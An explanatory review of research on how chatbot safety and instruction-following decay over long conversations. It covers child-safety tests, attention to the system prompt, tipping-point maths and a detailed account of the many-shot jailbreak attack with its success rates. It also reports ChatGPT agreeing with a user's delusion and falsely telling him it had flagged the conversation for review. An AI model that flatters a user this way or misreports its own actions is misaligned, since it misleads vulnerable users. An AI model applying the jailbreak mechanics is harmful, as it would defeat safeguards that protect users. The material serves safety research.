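The earlier *ADVERSA* result, in which conversations with an unsuccessful attacker settled into refusal, may be consistent with these figures, although it seems to contradict them. If a model's early replies influence its later ones, a conversation should tend to continue as it started, whether with refusals or concessions. Conversations would then split into two groups, and the average would fall as more of them moved from refusing to conceding and few moved back. Neither experiment tested this directly.

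### Children's follow-up questions

Replies can get worse even when users are not hostile. In *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI*, researchers at the University of Michigan had a language model play a child aged 7 to 11 who asks five questions in a row. They ran 100 scenarios with each of 12 models. Another model scored every reply from 1 to 5 on content safety, fit to the child's age, emotional support, moral guidance and setting boundaries. For each model, the researchers fitted a straight line to the average of those scores, whose slope gives the points lost with each further reply.

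They ran the test twice, once with no mention of age and once with a line in the system prompt telling the model it was talking to a child aged 7 to 11.

| Model | Points lost per reply, age not stated | Points lost per reply, age stated |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.198 | 0.206 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.180 | 0.222 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.143 | 0.168 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.110 | 0.160 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.060 | 0.017 |
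| GPT-5 Mini | 0.001 | 0.011 |
| Gemma 4 31B | −0.022 | 0.011 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.041 | 0.031 |

A slope of 0.2 means a loss of about 0.8 points on the five-point scale between the first reply and the fifth. The weaker models lost that much or a little less, while the stronger ones stayed almost level. These are averages across topics, and some topics had steeper declines. When the age was stated, Llama 3.3 70B lost 0.516 points per reply in the conversations about self-harm, or about two points over the five replies. Claude Haiku 4.5 stayed level on the same topic.

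In this test, stating the child's age in the system prompt raised the scores from the start but did not slow their decline over five replies. The difference in slope between the two conditions was not statistically significant.

The researchers attribute the decline mostly to generic refusals and a loss of warmth, especially in the Llama models, rather than to harmful content. When the age was not stated, Llama 3.3 70B lost 0.307 points per reply on emotional support and 0.056 on content safety. Counting refusals would have missed this decline.

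Some of the slope may come from the questions, because the simulated child had a goal, such as using innocent follow-ups to draw out an explanation unsuitable for its age. The fifth question was therefore often harder to answer well than the first. But every model faced the same scenarios, so the large differences between models must come mostly from the models. Human annotators rated 70 percent of a sample of the simulated questions as clearly childlike and another 26 percent as having minor problems. No one has calibrated the scoring model's numbers against expert scores.

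### A million words with ChatGPT

Experiments of five or even 51 replies are much shorter than the conversations that prompted much of the public concern. Allan Brooks, a Canadian small-business owner, spent about 300 hours over three weeks in 2025 in a ChatGPT conversation of more than a million words. *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025) reports that ChatGPT convinced him that he had discovered a powerful new mathematical formula and that the fate of the world depended on him. He had no history of mental illness.

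Steven Adler, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, obtained the transcripts with Brooks's permission. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) describes how Brooks, after realising that ChatGPT had been encouraging a delusion, asked it to report the conversation to OpenAI. ChatGPT replied that it was escalating the matter for review, and later that it had submitted several critical flags. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT could do neither. ChatGPT therefore failed to respond safely to a distressed user who was asking for help.

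Adler also ran part of the transcript through classifiers that OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab had built to study emotional well-being in ChatGPT. According to *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT's delusional spirals*, more than 85 percent of ChatGPT's messages in a 200-message sample showed "unwavering agreement" with Brooks, and more than 90 percent affirmed that he was unique.

These percentages show that ChatGPT behaved badly over a long stretch, but not that it got worse. Showing a decline would require the same measurement on the first few hours of the conversation, and ideally on ordinary conversations too, because the classifiers may flag a lot of agreement in any friendly chat. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, pointed to the model's inclination to agree with Brooks. A model that agreed too readily from the first message could have failed him without getting worse.

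Brooks broke out of the delusion with help from Google's Gemini, which had not taken part in the preceding weeks of conversation. This suggests that the long history may have contributed to the problem, but Gemini was also a different model, so the improvement could have come from better training instead of a fresh start. Adler has recommended that companies nudge users to end long sessions and start new ones, which would help mainly if the conversation history is the problem.

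A single case also can't show how often this happens, and Adler studied this one because it had ended badly. Nolan cites an estimate of at least 17 reported instances of delusional spirals after long conversations with chatbots. Stanford HAI's *AI's delusional spirals and what to do about them* describes the common pattern, in which a user offers a grandiose or paranoid idea, the model affirms it, and the conversation escalates because the model never pushes back as a friend or therapist would. This could happen even if the effect of the model's training didn't weaken, because a model that agrees at a constant rate will agree with more extreme things as the user's beliefs grow more extreme.

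### What newer models show

OpenAI told Nolan that Brooks had been using an earlier version of ChatGPT, and that the company had since strengthened the safeguards and begun encouraging breaks in long sessions. Developers' published scores, such as those of Claude Opus 4.5 on bad transcripts about suicide and self-harm, are evidence of some improvement, but they do not measure how replies change as a conversation gets longer.

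Studies that measure change over a conversation have mixed results. In the child-safety test, the stronger models changed little over five replies, and in the role-playing experiment, larger models lost less of their character. But newer or more capable models do not necessarily keep a steadier manner of speaking. In September 2026, Ding and colleagues added newer models to their comparison and found the widest variation yet. Claude Opus 5 had a gap of 1.20, larger than any in the original 23, while GPT-6 had almost none and Claude Fable 5.1 fell in between. It is unknown whether Opus 5 also drifts in how it handles harmful requests.

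### Whether drift continues or settles

Two groups of researchers have argued that a model's drift from its trained behaviour levels off instead of continuing at a steady rate. Steady drift would eventually defeat any safeguard, but if drift levels off, what matters is how far the model has moved by then.

Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, had models debate each other on 20 controversial topics for 20 turns. They turned each reply into a vector of 384 numbers that represents its meaning and style, and removed the part due to the topic. When each model debated a copy of itself, different models' conversations began alike and then separated, and each model's replies ended in their own region of the vector space. For each model, the researchers divided the distance between its final replies and those of the nearest other model by the spread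 among its own final replies. The ratios ran from 1.50 to 4.08, where a ratio above one means that a model's final replies lie closer to each other than to any other model's. The regions appeared again when the models had no side to argue and when the researchers repeated some of the debates.

They call these regions attractors, a term from dynamical systems for states that a system tends towards from many starting points. The state a conversation settles into can be strange, and it is not necessarily safe. Ko and Geiping cite Anthropic's report that over 90 percent of conversations between two copies of Claude Opus 4 ended in mutual gratitude and then sparse, symbolic messages.

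When two different models debated, each tended to move towards the other's region, though not equally. Claude Haiku pulled its partners strongly and changed little itself, while GPT-4.1 nano was easily moved. A human user may also pull a model, so where a chat ends up could depend as much on the user as on the model. Ko and Geiping did not study human users or measure safety, but their result matters for interpreting Salmani and Lewis, who used a copy of the model under test as the simulated user. Some of the decline Salmani and Lewis found may be due to how a model behaves when it talks to itself.

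Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, put the claim in mathematical form. At each turn t they compared the test model's probabilities for the next token, qₜ, with those of a reference model, pₜ, which was GPT-4.1 with the user's original goal in its input. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

Dₜ = Σ qₜ(y) · log( qₜ(y) / pₜ(y) )

where the sum runs over all possible tokens y. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as they come apart. Their model of how it changes is

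Dₜ₊₁ = Dₜ + g(Dₜ) + ηₜ − δₜ

Here g is a systematic push that depends on the current divergence, η is bounded random noise and δ is the effect of a reminder. If g raises the divergence when it is low and lowers it when it is high, the divergence settles around a level D* where the upward and downward pushes cancel.

One study tested three open models, Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters and Qwen 2 with 7 billion, over about ten turns. In one task, the model had to keep to a format while the user asked for changes that conflicted with it. In the other, the models played shop or airline customers with a goal. Divergence stayed within a fairly narrow band throughout. Restating the goal at turns 4 and 7 lowered it, and for the smaller Llama, the level at which it was estimated to settle fell from 20.4 to 17.6. In some runs, the drift resumed after the reminder.

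The flat curves are the better evidence that divergence levels off, because the method for estimating the settling level would produce one from almost any data. Dongre and colleagues fit a line to the change in divergence at each turn, ΔD = a + b·D, and estimate the settling level as D* = −a/b. They interpret a negative b as a force pulling the model back. But random noise alone produces a negative b, since a drop tends to follow an unusually high value. Suppose the true divergence rises steadily from 10 to 19 over ten turns, with no restoring force, and each measurement has random error with a standard deviation of 2. The fit then gives b of roughly −0.4 and a settling level of about 17, even though the true value has already passed 17 and is still rising.

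The curves could also be flat because GPT-4.1 and the test model drifted together. Both read the same growing conversation, and any drift they shared would leave the divergence unchanged. Dongre and colleagues also measured consistency with a goal rather than harm avoidance, and ten turns are too few to rule out a slow decline.

The longer experiments fit levelling off better than steady decline, but only partly. In coding sessions, the shift in manner appeared by the first measurement and then eased slightly over thousands of steps. The main runs gave the models only about 30,000 characters of history at each point, which explains part of this flatness, although runs with the full history gave the same pattern. The role-playing models moved towards their behaviour without a role, which is a natural stopping point. In Salmani and Lewis's conversations, the decline slowed sharply after the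 first few replies, but safety was still falling near the end. By then fewer than a third of replies were safe on average, so levelling off there would hardly help users.

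## Fading attention to the system prompt, and methods that restore it

The best-known explanation for drift is that the system prompt receives less of the model's attention as a conversation grows. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proposed it in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, the Harvard-led study that also introduced the early benchmark of instruction drift and a method for restoring some of the lost attention.

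The researchers had two copies of one chat model talk to each other under different system prompts. One copy, the agent, was being tested, and the other played the user. For example, the agent might be told "Always reply in French" and the user to respond with lots of joy. The user copy opened with a stock question, such as one about celebrity culture, and the two exchanged messages for eight rounds. The researchers then went back to each round, replaced the user's message with a probe question and had the agent answer again. For the French prompt, the probe asked what to do in London as a tourist. A short program scored the answer from 0 to 1, in this case by estimating the probability that the text was French.

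The benchmark has 100 system prompts, each with its own scoring program. The prompts cover multiple-choice answers, the agent's character, the format of its answers, facts to remember and the language it speaks. Some probes make the instruction harder to follow. For example, a model told to be joyful is asked to describe its most disappointing experience.

Li and colleagues had two copies of a model talk to each other, one as the agent and one as the user, with randomly paired system prompts. Across 200 conversations, Meta's LLaMA2-chat-70B followed its system prompt less and less, and the loss was significant within eight rounds. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 held up better but still lost 10 percent. The agent also gradually took on the user copy's instruction, even though it saw only the messages written under that instruction. The agent still drifted when the user copy had no system prompt, so the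 user copy's instruction can't be the whole cause.

### The share of attention on the system prompt

To look for a mechanism, Li and colleagues added up the attention weights on the system prompt each time the model produced a token:

π(t) = Σ wᵢ, summed over the tokens of the system prompt

Here t is the position of the latest token and wᵢ is the weight on token i. A π of 0.10 means a tenth of the attention goes to the system prompt.

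If every token drew the same weight, π would equal the system prompt's length divided by t, regardless of who wrote the text after the prompt. With a 100-token system prompt, the share would fall from 20 to 10 percent over a reply that runs from position 500 to position 1,000. In 12 conversations, Li and colleagues instead found that the share stayed almost level while the model wrote a reply, then dropped sharply before its next one. Simple dilution can't produce these steps, because the number of tokens grows just as steadily within a reply as between replies.

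This measurement comes from only one of LLaMA2-7B's 1,024 attention heads (the parallel attention calculations in each layer), whereas the drift experiment used the model with 70 billion parameters.

Li and colleagues offer a geometric explanation for the steps. Earlier research had found that a network's activations tend to fill only a narrow cone in a space of thousands of dimensions. A convex cone is a set of vectors that contains every sum and every positive multiple of its members. Attention adds up vectors with positive weights, so if the system prompt's tokens lie in such a cone and the model's matrices never move a vector out of it, everything the model computes from those tokens stays in the cone, including the tokens it generates. This would account for the level stretches. A user's text can point in any direction, so it widens the cone and makes the system prompt's region a smaller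 part of the whole, which would account for the drops.

The proof needs strong assumptions. It leaves out normalisation and the small neural network that each layer applies after attention, and it treats the last layer's output as the next token's vector. It also assumes that the cone survives multiplication by every matrix involved. One result for user text assumes that tokens point in random directions, and guarantees that the cone fills the whole space after about four user tokens per dimension. The 70-billion-parameter model has 8,192 dimensions, so this would take more than 32,000 tokens, eight times what LLaMA2 can read at once. Another result makes the more realistic assumption that user text adds only a few new directions.

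A more basic gap is that a cone limits where vectors can lie but not how much attention each one draws, so the model's own tokens could all stay inside the cone and still take attention from the system prompt by sheer number. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they did not track how tokens are distributed within the cones. A simpler explanation may be that this head largely ignored the reply in progress and spread its attention over earlier messages, which would keep π level until the reply was finished and joined the history. Measuring where the rest of the attention goes would distinguish the two explanations.

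### Split-softmax

If the model attends too little to the system prompt, software can force it to attend more. Split-softmax, the method of Li and colleagues, replaces the share π with πᵏ, where k is a number between 0 and 1. Because π is below 1, raising it to such a power makes it larger. Each weight on the system prompt is multiplied by πᵏ/π to reach the new total. The other weights must now sum to 1 − πᵏ instead of 1 − π, which fixes their multiplier too:

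wᵢ′ = wᵢ · πᵏ / π, for tokens in the system prompt

wᵢ′ = wᵢ · (1 − πᵏ) / (1 − π), for all other tokens

The attention weights of the two groups sum to πᵏ + (1 − πᵏ) = 1, as they must. The proportions within each group don't change, so a word that received twice as much attention as another word in its group still does. With k = 1 nothing changes, and with k = 0 all attention goes to the system prompt.

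With k = 0.5, for example, split-softmax takes the square root of the system prompt's share of attention. A share of 0.10 becomes 0.32, about three times as much, and a share of 0.02 becomes 0.14, about seven times as much. The multiplier therefore grows as attention fades, without the software needing to track the conversation's length. The boosted share still fades, falling by a factor of 2.2 between those two points while the original share falls by a factor of 5. If the original share π shrinks in proportion to 1/t, the boosted share shrinks in proportion to 1/tᵏ. In theory, then, split-softmax raises the starting level and slows the decay.

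Li and colleagues compared it with two other methods. System prompt repetition inserts the system prompt again before the user's messages, where the user doesn't see it, with a probability that sets the strength. Classifier-free guidance runs the model twice for every token, with and without the system prompt, and exaggerates the difference:

log p̂ = log p₀ + g · (log p₁ − log p₀)

Here p₁ is a token's probability with the system prompt and p₀ is its probability without it. The strength g is 1 for ordinary prompting and larger for guidance. If the prompt doubles a token's probability from 0.1 to 0.2, guidance with g = 2 doubles it again to 0.4, before rescaling so that all probabilities sum to one.

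Any of these methods, if made strong enough, can make the model follow its system prompt closely but perform poorly at most other tasks. A fair comparison therefore uses settings that do equal damage to the model's other abilities. Li and colleagues measured this damage by asking the model questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, at the fourth turn of a conversation. They then compared how well the methods kept LLaMA2-chat-70B to its instructions at settings that lowered the MMLU score by about the same amount. The conversations ran to 16 turns and used 20 pairings of five system prompts, one from each group, which is a small sample.

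| Method | Where it did best | Main cost besides MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier-free guidance | First round, then it fell away | Runs the model twice |
| Split-softmax | Early rounds | Needs access to the model's attention weights |
| System prompt repetition | Later rounds | Fills the context window with copies |

Overall, split-softmax kept the model at least as close to its instructions as repetition and guidance did for the same loss on MMLU, and it gained most where a larger loss was acceptable. But the ranking changed with conversation length, and the late rounds matter most here. Repetition probably does best in those rounds because a recent copy of the prompt is always near the end of the transcript. Guidance probably fails because it can only amplify the influence the prompt still has, and once the history dominates both runs, there is little difference left to amplify.

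For all three methods, every setting that improved adherence also lowered MMLU accuracy. Li and colleagues leave open whether this trade-off is unavoidable.

The five system prompts were about style, format and facts. Li and colleagues warn that a model that drifts from a safety prompt becomes easier to jailbreak, but none of their experiments included a harmful request or a safety rule.

### Does fading attention cause the drift?

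Li and colleagues observed that adherence and attention fall over the same rounds, in different sizes of the same model. They describe this as co-occurrence and treat the causal link as a hypothesis. The success of split-softmax only partly supports that hypothesis, because extra attention to an instruction may help whatever the cause of the drift. It could improve adherence even in the first round, before attention has faded. To show that fading caused the drift, a researcher would have to hold the share of attention on the system prompt constant over a conversation and find that the drift disappeared.

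Later researchers have often adopted this explanation without testing it. *Rhea* (2025), which proposes a method for keeping models following instructions over many turns, attributes their lapses to a combination of drifting, polluted and diluted attention. In its example, a user asks for every reply to begin with the letter "o", but only one does. The paper traces the problem to standard attention giving every token equal weight. Standard attention does not do this, and the steps in π are evidence that the weights were unequal in LLaMA2. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) is more careful. It describes its results as compatible with attention decay but notes that it did not measure attention.

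The main rival explanation is competition, in which the instruction is still available to the model but something else in the transcript influences it more. Competition explains why the agent took on its partner's instruction better than fading does, since a model that had only lost its own prompt would return to its default manner instead of adopting someone else's. Camassa and Shiller (2026), in *Do as I Say, Not as I Do*, directly pit an instruction against a number of earlier assistant replies that break it.

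Patel, Wang and Fan (2025) studied a conflict of this kind in *Deficient Executive Control in Transformer Attention*, using the Stroop task. The task shows colour words printed in coloured ink, such as "red" in blue, and asks for the colour of the ink. People slow down because reading the word is automatic, but they can usually suppress it. The leading models of early 2025 failed as the list of words grew. Patel and colleagues conclude that these models lack executive control, the human ability to settle conflicts between competing responses. In the version later published in PNAS Nexus (abstract reproduced by Neuroscience News), they attribute this to the architecture, which has no explicit component for executive control. Patel told PsyPost (*Advanced AI models suffer a near total collapse on classic psychology test*) that human attention also has separate systems for alertness and for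 orienting towards a stimulus.

The Stroop result comes from one long prompt, with no system prompt or conversation, and its evidence for a missing mechanism is the model's wrong answers. It still suggests a useful distinction between fading and conflict. If instructions fail through fading, any long text should weaken a safety rule, even if the text is harmless. If they fail through conflict, the rule should survive a long chat about gardening but weaken when something in the transcript pulls the model towards breaking it. In that case, giving the rule a larger share of attention would help only by strengthening it against that pull.

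### A test with a placebo

Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, comes closer to a causal test. Xiang took pairs of prompts, followed both prompts in a pair with the same human-written text, and compared the model's activations along that text. Since the text was identical, any difference in the activations had to come from the prompt. The size of the difference after t tokens fell roughly as a power law,

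difference ∝ 1/t^α

where α = 1 is the rate at which a fixed prompt's share shrinks if attention is uniform. In small trained models, with 160 million to 1.5 billion parameters, α was about 0.55 to 0.7 beyond the first layers. At α = 0.6, a hundredfold increase in text leaves about 6 percent of the original difference, against 1 percent at α = 1.

The trace fades more slowly than it would from dilution alone, partly because tokens after the prompt absorb some information about it and pass it on to later tokens, a process Xiang calls relay. Relay carries almost all of the late trace in untrained networks, and training weakens it early. The size of the difference between the two prompts hardly affected α. The trace started higher for two unrelated sentences than for two that differed by one word, but it faded at the same rate. If instructions behave like this, wording a rule more forcefully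 would increase its initial influence but not slow its decline.

Xiang then added s·log(n/P) to the attention score of each prompt token and measured α again. Here n is the number of tokens so far, P is the length of the prompt and s is the strength of the boost. Attention weights are exponentials of scores, so s = 1 multiplies each prompt token's weight by n/P. If attention was uniform before the change, the prompt tokens together now weigh as much as n ordinary tokens, while the remaining tokens weigh n − P. The prompt's share of attention therefore stays near one half at any length. Unlike split-softmax, this boost can in principle cancel the dilution completely.

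As a placebo, Xiang gave the same boost to an equally long stretch of text just after the prompt, to check whether disturbing attention in any way makes the trace last longer. The increase in perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, shows how much the boost harms prediction. The figures are for layer 11 of the 160-million-parameter model.

| Strength s | α, prompt boosted | α, placebo | Perplexity, prompt boosted | Perplexity, placebo |
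|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.65 | 0.65 | no change | no change |
| 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.63 | +2.6% | +1.3% |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.53 | +16.1% | +10.3% |

Boosting the prompt flattened the decay much more than the placebo did. The placebo had some effect, probably because the text right after the prompt already carries a trace of it. A version tuned separately for each attention head removed or reversed the decay, but it raised perplexity by at least 140 percent, which makes it useless in practice. Xiang concludes that dilution is necessary for the forgetting in these networks. That is a fair conclusion about the prompt's trace in the activations, but the trace is not the same as obedience to the prompt, and the networks in this part of the work had not been trained as chat assistants.

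Xiang tested chat versions of Qwen2.5 with the system prompt "answer only in French". When the smallest model wrote a single text of 2,048 tokens, the share of texts entirely in French rose from 31 to 94 percent at s = 0.5. The gain was smaller when the 1.5-billion-parameter model held eight-turn conversations with a user who wrote in English. Without a boost, 78 percent of these conversations stayed in French throughout. A boost that grew with length raised this to 84 or 91 percent, depending on its strength, and a constant boost of the same average size raised it to 84 or 88 percent. Each condition had 32 conversations, so the gap between 78 and 91 percent is four conversations, and Xiang treats the differences as trends.

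If the failures came from attention to the system prompt fading with length, a boost that grows with length should beat a constant one, but here it had no clear advantage. Xiang interprets this as evidence that extra attention to the instruction helps whether or not the boost grows. Eight turns may be too few to reveal a difference, but so far the boosts seem to raise the starting level more than they prevent decay.

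The boost had side effects beyond perplexity. The share of single long texts that discussed the instruction in their second half rose from 19 percent to between 56 and 69 percent, although much of that discussion was filler the model wrote after its story had ended. In the conversations, replies were about 10 percent shorter. A model that keeps mentioning its suicide-prevention rule to a user who wants help with cooking would be tiresome, and the user might learn to ignore it.

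Xiang's results also cast doubt on π as a measurement. In fully trained networks, a few tokens, often the very first one, receive a large share of attention but pass on almost no information. These attention sinks count towards the system prompt's share because the prompt comes first. After training, attention weights no longer predicted how fast the prompt's trace faded. A high π may therefore overstate a system prompt's influence, and a falling π may partly reflect a change in the sinks. Xiang's explanation for drift, a share that shrinks as 1/t, is also hard to reconcile with the steps that Li and colleagues found. One study used continuous prose and the other used chat turns, so testing one model on both would show whether the turns explain the difference.

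Dongre and colleagues found that drift levels off, which fits dilution, at least in shape. If attention were uniform, a system prompt of 100 tokens followed by rounds of 300 tokens would receive 25 percent of it after the first round, 5 percent after the sixth and 0.6 percent after the fifty-first. Most of the loss comes early, so a flattening curve is weak evidence against fading attention.

Another experiment bears on safety rules, though Xiang did not design it for that purpose. Models wrote freely from a prompt, and a simple classifier read only a short stretch of the text at token 512. When two similar prompts differed in a detail, in phrasing or in genre, the classifier could no longer tell which had produced the text. It could still tell prompts in different languages apart more than 80 percent of the time. The prompt's language persisted because each French sentence a model writes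 makes another French sentence more likely. Any instruction that shapes every reply is reinforced in the same way. The meal planner's calorie rule does not affect the transcript until it is needed, so it depends entirely on the model's attention to the original instruction. If this is right, experiments with French replies underestimate how fast a rarely used safeguard fades.

### A formula for tipping points

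Neil Johnson and Frank Yingjie Huo, physicists at George Washington University, used attention to predict a sudden failure instead of a gradual one. In *Jekyll-and-Hyde Tipping Point in an AI's Behavior* (2025), they described attention "spreading so thin it suddenly snaps". They gave a fuller version in *Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI* (2026). The journal Patterns published the work on 8 October 2026, according to Live Science's *Simple math can predict when AI is about to go rogue*.

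They reduce the whole model to a single attention head. Let B be the average vector for good answers to a question, such as "the Earth is round", and D the average for bad ones, such as "the Earth is flat". The pieces of the conversation so far have vectors P₁, P₂ and so on. The dot product of two vectors is large when they are long and point the same way. After n good answers, the head weights each earlier piece by the exponential of its dot product with B, adds everything up, and gives the good answer again if the total has a larger dot product with B than with D. Every further good answer adds another copy of B to the total. Setting the two dot products equal and solving for n gives the tipping point:

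n* = Σᵢ (Pᵢ·B − Pᵢ·D) exp(Pᵢ·B/T) / [(B·D − B·B) exp(B·B/T)]

rounded up to a whole number, where T is a constant that depends on the model's size. The top of the fraction is the lead that the conversation gives to the good answer. The bottom is the amount by which each good answer wears the lead down. Wearing down happens only if B·D is larger than B·B, which means that a good answer leans further towards the bad one than towards itself. That sounds odd, but it can happen when D is the longer vector. If B·D is smaller, the model never tips, and more good answers only make it steadier. *ADVERSA*'s conversations that settled into refusal would fit that case.

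Johnson and Huo illustrate the formula with two-dimensional vectors, B = (0.8, 0) and D = (0.9, 0.5), and T set to 1. Their example conversation has four pieces, with the neutral A = (0.4, −0.3) first and last and two identical pieces C in between. When C = (0.2, 0.2), which leans towards D, n* = 1, so the model tips after one good answer. When C = (−0.2, −0.2), which leans away from D, n* = 4.

In this model, a system prompt is another part of the conversation. A good one adds to the lead and so delays the tipping point, but it can't prevent tipping as long as B·D exceeds B·B. Training can prevent it by moving the vectors until the inequality reverses, though Johnson and Huo add that a new topic or an adversarial prompt may restore the original inequality. The formula also predicts a sudden change in each conversation. An average over many conversations with different tipping points would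 still fall smoothly, so the gradual decline that Salmani and Lewis measured is consistent with this prediction.

There is little evidence that the formula works for long conversations. Johnson and Huo tested it on six models, including GPT-2, that are tiny by current standards (124 to 410 million parameters). It was right in 16 of 18 cases, and both errors involved negation, as in "The Earth is not flat". But a rule that always predicted an immediate bad answer was right in 13 of the 18, because in those cases the model failed from the start. That leaves at most five cases that could test whether the formula predicts a late failure. The published version was right in 18 of 19 cases on seven models, according to Europa Press' *Una sencilla fórmula matemática predice cuándo los chatbots de IA se descontrolarán* (2026).

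For larger models, Johnson and Huo rely on a test by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, which found harmful content in 53 percent of 1,200 ChatGPT responses to risky prompts. They argue that the failures match the formula, for example in how harmful replies grew more severe once they had begun. They could not compute n* for ChatGPT because doing so requires the model's internal vectors. Many other explanations would predict the same pattern.

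In their most striking demonstration, reported by Europa Press, they put the same questions about vaccines, hurting people and self-harm to the same models in two different orders, and every answer was undesirable in one order and acceptable in the other. The simplified formula does not produce this by itself, because it sums over the earlier pieces of the conversation and a sum is the same in any order. Order can matter through the replies, because the model's answer to each question joins the transcript before the next question arrives. A bad answer early on would then count as one more piece leaning towards D.

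## Many harmful examples in the context and the power law they follow

A model can start giving harmful answers even while it attends fully to its system prompt, if the transcript contains enough harmful answers for it to copy. In *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (2024), Anil, Durmus and colleagues measured how many it takes. Their attack fills one long prompt with invented exchanges containing harmful answers, called shots, and ends with the attacker's real request. According to Anthropic's summary of the research, also titled *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), context windows grew from about 4,000 tokens at the start of 2023 to a million or more in some models by spring 2024, which made room for hundreds of shots.

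### From five examples to 256

Most of the experiments used Claude 2.0, an Anthropic model from 2023, and covered three kinds of harm. Some questions asked for help with violence, deception, discrimination, or illegal and regulated goods. Others were yes-or-no questions that reveal traits such as psychopathy. The rest were harmless questions, and the harmful response was to insult the person asking. For the requests for help, a classifier decided whether Claude had refused, and it was right on about 98 percent of 2,000 replies that the researchers had labelled by hand.

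The table gives the share of requests for help that Claude 2.0 answered harmfully.

| Shots | Violence and hatred | Deception | Discrimination | Illegal or regulated goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| 8 | 0% | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| 16 | 0% | 6% | 2% | 0% |
| 32 | 4% | 18% | 8% | 12% |
| 64 | 14% | 37% | 33% | 31% |
| 128 | 29% | 51% | 64% | 40% |
| 205 | 39% | 73% | 68% | 57% |

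Anil and colleagues write that the attack fails completely with 5 shots and works consistently with 256. "Consistently" doesn't mean every time, since Claude still refused most of the requests about violence at 205 shots. But success rates were still rising at the longest prompts, which ran to nearly 70,000 tokens, or roughly 300 tokens per shot. The final questions were the same at every length, so this is decay in the strict sense, though the history that causes it is hostile.

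The number of shots needed depends on the harm. Claude insulted people more than half the time after about 8 shots and more than 90 percent of the time after 256. On the psychopathy questions, about 128 shots were enough to make all five models tested (Claude 2.0, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Meta's Llama 2 70B, and Mistral 7B) give the harmful answer nearly every time. Another part of the team repeated the attack with its own code on 200 requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark of harmful behaviour. With 128 shots, Claude 2.0 complied 31 percent of the time. The best attack that HarmBench's creators had tried on the same model succeeded 2 percent of the time.

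### Intercept, exponent and floor

Counting harmful replies gives no information while the count is zero, although the model may already be moving towards a harmful reply. Anil and colleagues therefore also measured the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of given harmful replies, which is −log P, where P is the probability that the model assigns to the reply. An NLL of 20 corresponds to a probability of about two in a billion, and an NLL of 2 to about 14 percent. Averaged over many requests, the NLL followed a power law in the number of shots n:

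NLL(n) = C·n^(−α) + K

C sets the intercept, which stands for the model's resistance at the start. If K is zero, C is the NLL after a single example. The exponent α measures how fast further examples wear the resistance down. K is a floor that the NLL approaches but never crosses, however many examples the prompt contains. When K is zero, taking logarithms gives

log NLL = log C − α·log n

which is a straight line with slope −α on a graph with logarithmic axes. The paper describes the intercept as the model's resistance with no examples at all, but strictly the formula has no value at n = 0. An appendix fits a version that does, by replacing n with 1 + n/n₀, where n₀ is a further constant.

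Suppose that C = 20, α = 0.5 and K = 0, and that the model counts as having failed once the NLL falls to 2. Then 20/√n = 2, so the attack needs 100 shots. In general, for a threshold τ above K, it needs

n = (C / (τ − K))^(1/α)

The table shows what happens when a defence changes one or more of the three numbers. The last column assumes 300 tokens per shot.

| Defence | C | α | K | Shots needed | Tokens needed |
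|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 0.5 | 0 | 100 | 30,000 |
| Doubles C | 40 | 0.5 | 0 | 400 | 120,000 |
| Halves α | 20 | 0.25 | 0 | 10,000 | 3 million |
| Doubles C and halves α | 40 | 0.25 | 0 | 160,000 | 48 million |
| Raises K to 1 | 20 | 0.5 | 1 | 400 | 120,000 |
| Raises K to 3 | 20 | 0.5 | 3 | never enough | never enough |

With a window of 4,000 tokens, the undefended model is safe because only about 13 shots fit. With a window of 200,000 tokens, the attack succeeds even against the defence that doubles C. If the window grows 250-fold, from 4,000 to a million tokens, C has to grow about sixteenfold to offset the increase when the exponent α is 0.5. Halving α keeps the model safe even at a million tokens.

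The threshold in this example suits short answers such as yes or no. For full written replies, the measured NLLs were in the hundreds even at shot counts where Claude often complied, because any exact wording of a long reply is very improbable but the model can comply in many other wordings. The law therefore predicts the trend in the NLL well, but not the value at which the model starts to fail. Finding that value requires counting how often its actual replies comply.

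### Why a power law

Anil and colleagues also gave the model underlying Claude 2.0, before its training as an assistant, growing numbers of worked examples from six harmless tests, including logic puzzles, trivia and common-sense questions. The NLL of the right answers fell as a power law here too. This suggests that the attack relies on ordinary in-context learning, in which case the weakness may be hard to remove without making the model less useful. However, similar curves can have different causes, and the researchers present the link as a hypothesis.

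A simplified model in an appendix shows how such a law could arise. Suppose one attention head gives equal weight to each of n examples and passes on the average of their vectors, which the rest of the network uses to answer the question. The examples vary, so the average differs from its long-run value by a random error that shrinks as 1/√n. Errors in opposite directions cancel when averaged over many prompts, which leaves an effect proportional to the square of the error, or 1/n. The chance of a harmful reply thus approaches its limit as a power law with an exponent of 1. The first token in the text also loses attention as examples accumulate, which adds a second 1/n term. The exponent is always 1 in this basic form, but the exponents measured in real models varied, so the simplified model is at best a sketch of the mechanism.

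The exponent varied with model size. In the Claude 2.0 family, larger models learned faster from the context, so the attack needed fewer examples. With C = 20 and a threshold of 2, for example, raising α from 0.5 to 0.7 would cut the number of shots from 100 to 27. The effect of size may not hold for every task. In an older family of models with up to 52 billion parameters, an equation whose exponent did not depend on size fitted two ordinary tests well, one of truthfulness and one of school mathematics, but failed on the psychopathy questions.

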